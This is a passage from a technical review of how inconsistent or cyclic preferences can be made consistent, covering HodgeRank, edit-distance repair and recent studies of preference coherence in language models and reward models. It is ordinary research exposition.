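Another reader gave an argument that could support removing the curl. A flow without divergence preserves volume. If the possible states have a finite volume, Poincaré's recurrence theorem implies that almost every starting point eventually comes back arbitrarily close to itself, which is near enough to a cycle for a money pump. This fairly describes the part that the decomposition discards, provided the flow stays inside the region. But the agent follows the whole field, not just that part. The coffee drinker with the field V spirals in to (0, 1) and stays there. A dealer could still make a net 2π dollars per lap by trading her round the unit circle, since V has the same curl as (−y, x), but the curl costs her money only if someone offers her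 such trades.

Linsefors's distinction can be expressed mathematically by assigning each history the sum of the field's push along its path. A lap of the unit circle under (−y, x), for example, adds 2π. These sums rank histories consistently whether or not the field has curl. If two people each pay 2π dollars for a lap, the one who values the lap itself, like a passenger on a carousel, gets what she wanted, while the one who only wanted a better cup of coffee has paid for nothing. The same vector field describes both people, so whether to remove the curl depends on facts about the agent that the field leaves out.

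The other line of criticism concerned groups. One commenter argued that people should try to understand how intransitive preferences can be collectively rational, instead of treating them as individual failures and removing them. The standard example is a Condorcet cycle. Suppose three voters rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each voter is consistent, yet majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. HodgeRank gives the three options equal scores.

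Continuous preferences can behave in the same way. Beth Barnes pointed Aird and Shovelain to research on differentiable games, where the players' combined adjustments may not be the gradient of any function. Suppose one player controls x and wants to maximise −xy, while another controls y and wants to maximise xy. The first player's slope is −y and the second's is x. If each follows their own slope, together they move along (−y, x) and circle the origin forever, even though each has a well-defined utility function.

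The commenter who defended collective cycles also worried about giving a very powerful AI a single utility function to maximise, and sketched a "humble" alternative, a kind of democratic referee. The referee would make changes that benefit some people and harm nobody. It would block other changes only if a majority preferred the status quo and that preference was not part of a majority cycle, so it would block nothing in the Condorcet example. The commenter did not present this as a moral ideal, and admitted that the referee would leave in place a tyrant who already held all the resources, though it would stop a would-be tyrant from taking them.

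A reader replied that such an AI would still need to weigh people against each other. If it finds $100 on the ground, it can give the money to either of two people, and neither choice harms anyone. Choosing requires weights, which amount to a joint utility function. If the AI can acquire far more than people can get for themselves, those weights could determine most of the future. The reader suggested settling such questions democratically, without specifying how, and acknowledged that majorities might then impose large losses on minorities for small gains.

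A second reply was that a system gives up little by being consistent, because if some other system can bring about an acceptable world, a consistent one can too, by ranking that world highest. The commenter accepted this for a correct utility function, but argued that a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong one could lead to a much worse outcome than a humble system that left more decisions to others. The commenter was then asked whether consistent preferences could include valuing other agents' power. They probably could, for instance by ranking histories partly by how much people decided for themselves. But that only helps if the designers give it the right weight, and the commenter was worried about what happens when they get the function wrong.

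Aird remained agnostic about whether to look for a consistent version of someone's preferences or to accept the intransitive ones and satisfy them as well as possible. He pointed out that a utility function can still reflect many values and the ways they interact. The commenter agreed, but objected that it must also put an exact figure on every trade-off, including how much a five-year-old's life is worth relative to an eighty-year-old's.

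## Later methods and tests, 2022 to 2026

### Fitting utilities to noisy choices

In 2022 Jan Kirchner looked for a way to get a utility function from a person who makes mistakes. Sorting outcomes by comparing two at a time is quick, but one wrong comparison can spoil the order. Kirchner therefore assumed that people perceive utilities with some random error, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

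P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(y) − u(x))).

The probability of choosing x is 50% when the two utilities are equal and 88% when x's utility is higher by 2. A small neural network assigned the utilities and was trained to make the observed choices as probable as possible. AI developers fit reward models to human comparisons of chatbot answers in the same way.

The network recovered the correct order even when 10% of the choices were random, a result that niplav later cited in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*. When Kirchner put a loop into the choices, the network gave the options in it similar utilities and still ordered the rest reasonably well. Kirchner thought the similar utilities might be informative, since people tend to confuse options they value about equally. That is plausible for hesitant choices but not for a loop of firm ones. If someone always chooses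 A over B, B over C and C over A, equal utilities fit best however strongly they feel. The three gaps in utility must add up to zero, so widening one worsens the fit to the other choices more than it improves the fit to its own.

A commenter imagined two rationality coaches advising someone who prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint, and mint to vanilla. One coach uses the Hodge decomposition and advises treating all three flavours as equally good. The other advises reversing one of the preferences. The commenter would send people to the first coach if they dislike breaking cycles arbitrarily, and to the second if they think losing their preferences is worse. The first coach's method would also take a reasonable amount of time.

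### The fewest changes or the best-fitting scores

In a 2022 draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav worked out the approach of changing as few preferences as possible. The draft credits Aird and Shovelain. niplav believed the idea was an independent reinvention, but acknowledged that it might have come from reading their post and forgetting it.

Each preference is an arrow between two options, and a missing arrow means the agent cannot compare them. The edit distance to a ranking is the number of arrows one must add or remove to reach it. Alice's loop of four cars is at distance 4 from the ranking A, B, C, D, because one must remove the arrow for D over A and add arrows for A over D, A over C and B over D. But the rankings that start with B, C or D and follow the loop from there are just as close. Edit distance also ignores strength, so it gives the same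 four rankings when Alice's preference for A over B is three times as strong as the others. HodgeRank reversed three of her preferences in that case.

niplav's first program measured the distance to every possible ranking. For one example with seven options and seven preferences, five of them in a loop, 49 of the 5,040 rankings tied for closest.

The full study proves that one can find the same rankings by removing the fewest arrows needed to leave no cycle, then filling in the missing comparisons in every compatible way. This is still NP-hard, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on all large cases. The study compares this method with HodgeRank, which is fast. For the comparison, every arrow has a strength of 1 and the result can include ties. Both methods leave consistent preferences unchanged.

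niplav then ran both methods on every possible set of preferences over up to five options, and on random samples of larger ones. With five options there are 25 possible arrows, counting those from an option to itself, and so 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 sets.

| Options | Closest rankings, on average | Sets with a single closest ranking | Consistent parts kept: edit distance | Consistent parts kept: HodgeRank |
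|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.63 | 28.1% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 4.91 | 16.4% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| 5 | 9.43 | 9.9% | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| 6 | 18.1 | 6.2% | 95.0% | 87.9% |
| 7 | 36.4 | 3.6% | 93.2% | 83.1% |

The number of closest rankings roughly doubles with each added option, but the number of possible rankings grows much faster, so the closest ones fall from 8% of all rankings for five options to under 1% for seven. Many of the ties come from missing information, not cycles. In a random set, on average half of the pairs have either no arrow or an arrow each way, so both orders fit equally well. An agent with a clear preference in every pair would probably have fewer closest rankings.

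The last two columns measure how often a repair preserves preferences that were already consistent, which an agent might reasonably want. For example, if her preferences are consistent among fruits and among dairy products but not among foods in general, the repair should leave her order of fruits alone. niplav finds each consistent group of options that cannot be enlarged without becoming inconsistent, and counts how often the repair keeps its order. Edit distance does better with four or more options, even though the count treats a tie as a preserved preference, which helps HodgeRank. With three options, HodgeRank scores 100% because it turns a three-way cycle into a three-way tie, which counts as keeping all three preferences, while each of the closest rankings keeps two.

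Any method that preserves every such group in at least one ranking must sometimes return a very large number of rankings. For example, ten three-way cycles can be stacked so that every option in a higher cycle beats every option in a lower one. Each largest consistent group contains two options from each cycle, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 groups. Preserving every group therefore takes at least 58 rankings, and this minimum grows exponentially with the number of cycles.

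Broad divisions between options are easier to preserve than finer structure. If the options divide into two sets and everything in one beats everything in the other, as with the gourmets' truffles and hamburgers, the closest rankings always preserve that division. HodgeRank also preserved it in every case niplav tried, including all cases with up to five options and random samples with up to 13, but niplav had no proof that it always does. niplav does not identify either method as clearly better.

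It also raises a difficulty for an AI that repairs its own preferences, one of the uses Aird and Shovelain had in mind. Such an AI may revise its concepts as it learns, and must then carry its old preferences over to new options. niplav shows that applying HodgeRank after every revision can give a different result from applying it once at the end. In the example, an option that links two others disappears in the second revision. An agent that repairs its preferences before that revision ends up slightly preferring one of the two remaining options, while an agent that waits until afterwards is indifferent between them.

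### Preferences over gambles

niplav's standard of consistency was the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which cover choices between lotteries as well as certain outcomes. An agent who satisfies them ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average utility of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. People often don't. In the Allais paradox, many prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. With u for the utility of each prize in millions, the first choice requires

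0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0),

and the second requires the reverse.

A graph with a weighted arrow between each pair of prizes cannot express the Allais pattern. If the weights are consistent, they are differences in utility and determine every choice between lotteries. If they are inconsistent, they still describe only pairs of prizes, while the Allais pattern depends on how the prizes are combined. Arrows in both directions would record a conflict but not which lotteries produce it. niplav also considered allowing any relation between lotteries. This can express every inconsistency, but such a relation may be infinite with no compact description, and niplav found no method for making it consistent.

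The 2022 draft had suggested vector fields here too. With three prizes, the possible lotteries form a triangle, and an arrow at each point can show how the agent wants to shift the probabilities. Removing curl would give the agent a consistent ranking of lotteries, but not necessarily one based on expected utility. For an agent who maximises expected utility, the arrows are the same everywhere, because moving 1% of probability from one prize to another is worth the same whatever the starting lottery. The arrows of someone with Allais preferences vary from point to point, but they can still be the gradient of a smooth function and so have zero curl.

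### How consistent are language models?

Whether language models need this kind of repair depends on how inconsistent their preferences are. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and fitted a model much like Kirchner's, in which each outcome has a mean utility μ and its own spread σ:

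P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved as models grew larger. In randomly sampled triples of outcomes, the probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. Coin flips would give 25%, since two of the eight possible results for a triple are cycles.

Averaging over both orders of the options matters for this result. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled A. But in either order, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking A as indifference and count it as a 50–50 choice, which made the fitted utilities predict other choices better. The variety of outcomes in the list also makes cycles less likely, because many triples contain outcomes of very different importance.

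Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a stricter test on more similar items. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair within four lists of 50 items. The models judged which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice to a runaway car, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The test was strong stochastic transitivity, under which, if A beats B in 60% of trials and B beats C in 90%, A must beat C in at least 90%. If A beats C in only 70%, the preferences fail the test even though they contain no cycle.

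The difference resembles the one between curl and circular preferences. Under Kirchner's formula, the logarithm of the odds of choosing x over y is u(x) − u(y), so the log-odds around any loop add up to zero, just as the circulation of a gradient field is zero. Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker condition than this but stronger than the absence of cycles, so a model can pass the 2025 test and fail this one.

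Some failures will occur by chance, so the researchers simulated how large they would be if each choice depended only on the gap between two items' overall win rates, plus sampling noise. The models' failures were larger than the simulated ones in all 27 combinations of model and dataset reported, even with the wording and order of the question held fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. Some preferences also formed cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

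Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with noise can explain the results, and they name the model in *Utility Engineering* among those they are testing. But strong stochastic transitivity follows only if the noise is equally large for every item, and that model lets it vary. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for A and 0.5 for the others. Then A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 92% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity even though the means have a single consistent order. Unequal noise could account for some of the failures, but not for a genuine cycle like the one with the athlete.

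Their own explanation is that a model's answers mix several orderings, each internally consistent, as votes do in a Condorcet cycle. A mixture of up to five orderings, plus a chance of answering at random, usually predicts held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ordering. On city populations, the orderings look like persistent errors. DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ordering ranks Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st, while two others that together account for 41% of its answers rank it third. The explanation is incomplete, because Gemma 3 12B fails the transitivity test on three datasets where the fit finds only one ordering.

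If the explanation is right, whether a repair loses anything of value depends on the source of the mixture. Averaging out a mistake about Denver loses nothing of value. In human answers to the runaway-car questions, however, the largest component (59%) favours protecting children and pregnant women, while another (26%) favours protecting people of high status. A least-squares score for the whole group would be a compromise between these preferences that perhaps nobody holds.

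For a third test, *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) also took statements from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote seven versions of each statement, forming a ladder from least to most desirable. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. They compared 100 ladders with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times, and counted a result as consistent if the model's rate of choosing the ladder statement never fell from one step to the next. The share of consistent results ranged from 10.1% for a GLM-4.5 base model to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, and averaged 59.5% over 16 model configurations.

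One small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure, and changing one answer in 20 moves a rate by five points, so these figures do not mean that 40% of preferences are cyclic. The rates mostly rose as they should, and the best-fitting curve that never falls explained 93% of their variation on average. When asked directly, the models preferred the higher of two steps 97% of the time. Many failures are therefore inconsistencies in the strength of a preference, in which a model prefers the improved A to A but chooses it over B slightly less often than it chooses A over B.

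The measure can also be too lenient, since a model that always chose the fixed statement would have a flat curve and a perfect score. This leniency may have improved the score of Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Its curves were flat and showed a statistically significant rise in only 58% of cases, the lowest share of any configuration.

Ajayi and colleagues found that scores did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning raised all three scores by 17 to 33 points but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Together, the three studies suggest that large models rarely have circular preferences among very different outcomes, but that the strengths of their preferences are much less consistent.

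### Training on cyclic comparisons

Cycles also matter when one language model judges another's answers during training. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges produced a cycle in 5% to 9% of cases when comparing four answers in pairs. The rate per triple would be lower, since four answers contain four triples. Their method removes the cycles before computing rewards. It orders the answers with a fast rule of thumb, moving unbeaten ones to the front and winless ones to the back, and placing the rest by wins minus losses. It then deletes every judgement that contradicts this order. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus losses.

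This is an approximate version of the first step in niplav's two-step method. It takes less than a millisecond when a question has at most eight answers. It breaks ties arbitrarily. If A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D, then A, B, C and D may get rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −3, although the judgements give no reason to rank A above C. HodgeRank would give A, B and C the same score.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with each method and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Over five runs, their method scored 52.9 ± 1.1 and HodgeRank 52.5 ± 1.0, a gap well within the variation between runs. Their method did better on coding (53.2 to 51.6) and slightly worse on mathematics and writing. Using each answer's win rate, without removing cycles, gave 51.6 ± 1.0. As niplav notes, HodgeRank's scores are just rescaled win rates when no judgements are tied. The training procedure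 removes differences of scale, so the 0.9-point gap between HodgeRank and win rates must come mainly from how they handle ties, or from chance. It is therefore hard to attribute the smaller 0.4-point gap between Liu and colleagues' method and HodgeRank to the removal of cycles.

The method assumes that cycles are mostly random errors by the judge, which is the assumption that Chawla and colleagues tested and rejected for other models and tasks. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the cycles instead. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model scores answer i against answer j as

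s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀ W vⱼ,

and converts the score into a probability with the same formula that Kirchner used. The number r is an ordinary reward. Each v is a list of numbers that a language model computes for the answer, scaled to length one, and W is a matrix for which swapping i and j reverses the sign of the last term.

In two dimensions, the last term can be the sine of the angle between the two vectors. Three answers with equal rewards and vectors 120 degrees apart then form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which each beats the next with a score of 0.87, or about 70% of the time. No fourth answer can beat all three through its vector alone, because the sines of its angles to them add up to zero. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a cycle in which no answer can beat every member this way. The separate reward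 solves this, because an answer whose reward is 2 higher than the others' beats each of them at least 73% of the time.

A theorem from game theory justifies the split by showing that any such score function divides uniquely into a difference of rewards and a cyclic part that averages zero against all possible opponents. This is close to the Hodge decomposition, and it raises a problem like that of the coffee drinker's disc, because the average depends on which opponents are included and how they are weighted. The theorem assumes uniform weights. The trained model only approximates the split, because its vectors are assumed to average zero but are not constructed to do so.

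The hybrid model outperformed both a purely scalar reward model and a purely cyclic one on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models identify better answers. The gain was 1.23% when the hybrid was built on the small model Gemma-2B-it. This is modest evidence for the cyclic part, because a model can identify better answers without representing any cycles.

Keeping the cyclic part also changes what counts as the best behaviour. Huang and colleagues train a language model towards a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. They start with the scalar reward and gradually add the cyclic part. If three answers beat one another in a cycle by equal margins and are the only options, HodgeRank scores them equally, so a model that always gave the first would do as well as any other. At the equilibrium, the model must give each answer a third of the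 time, because any answer it always gave would lose to another.
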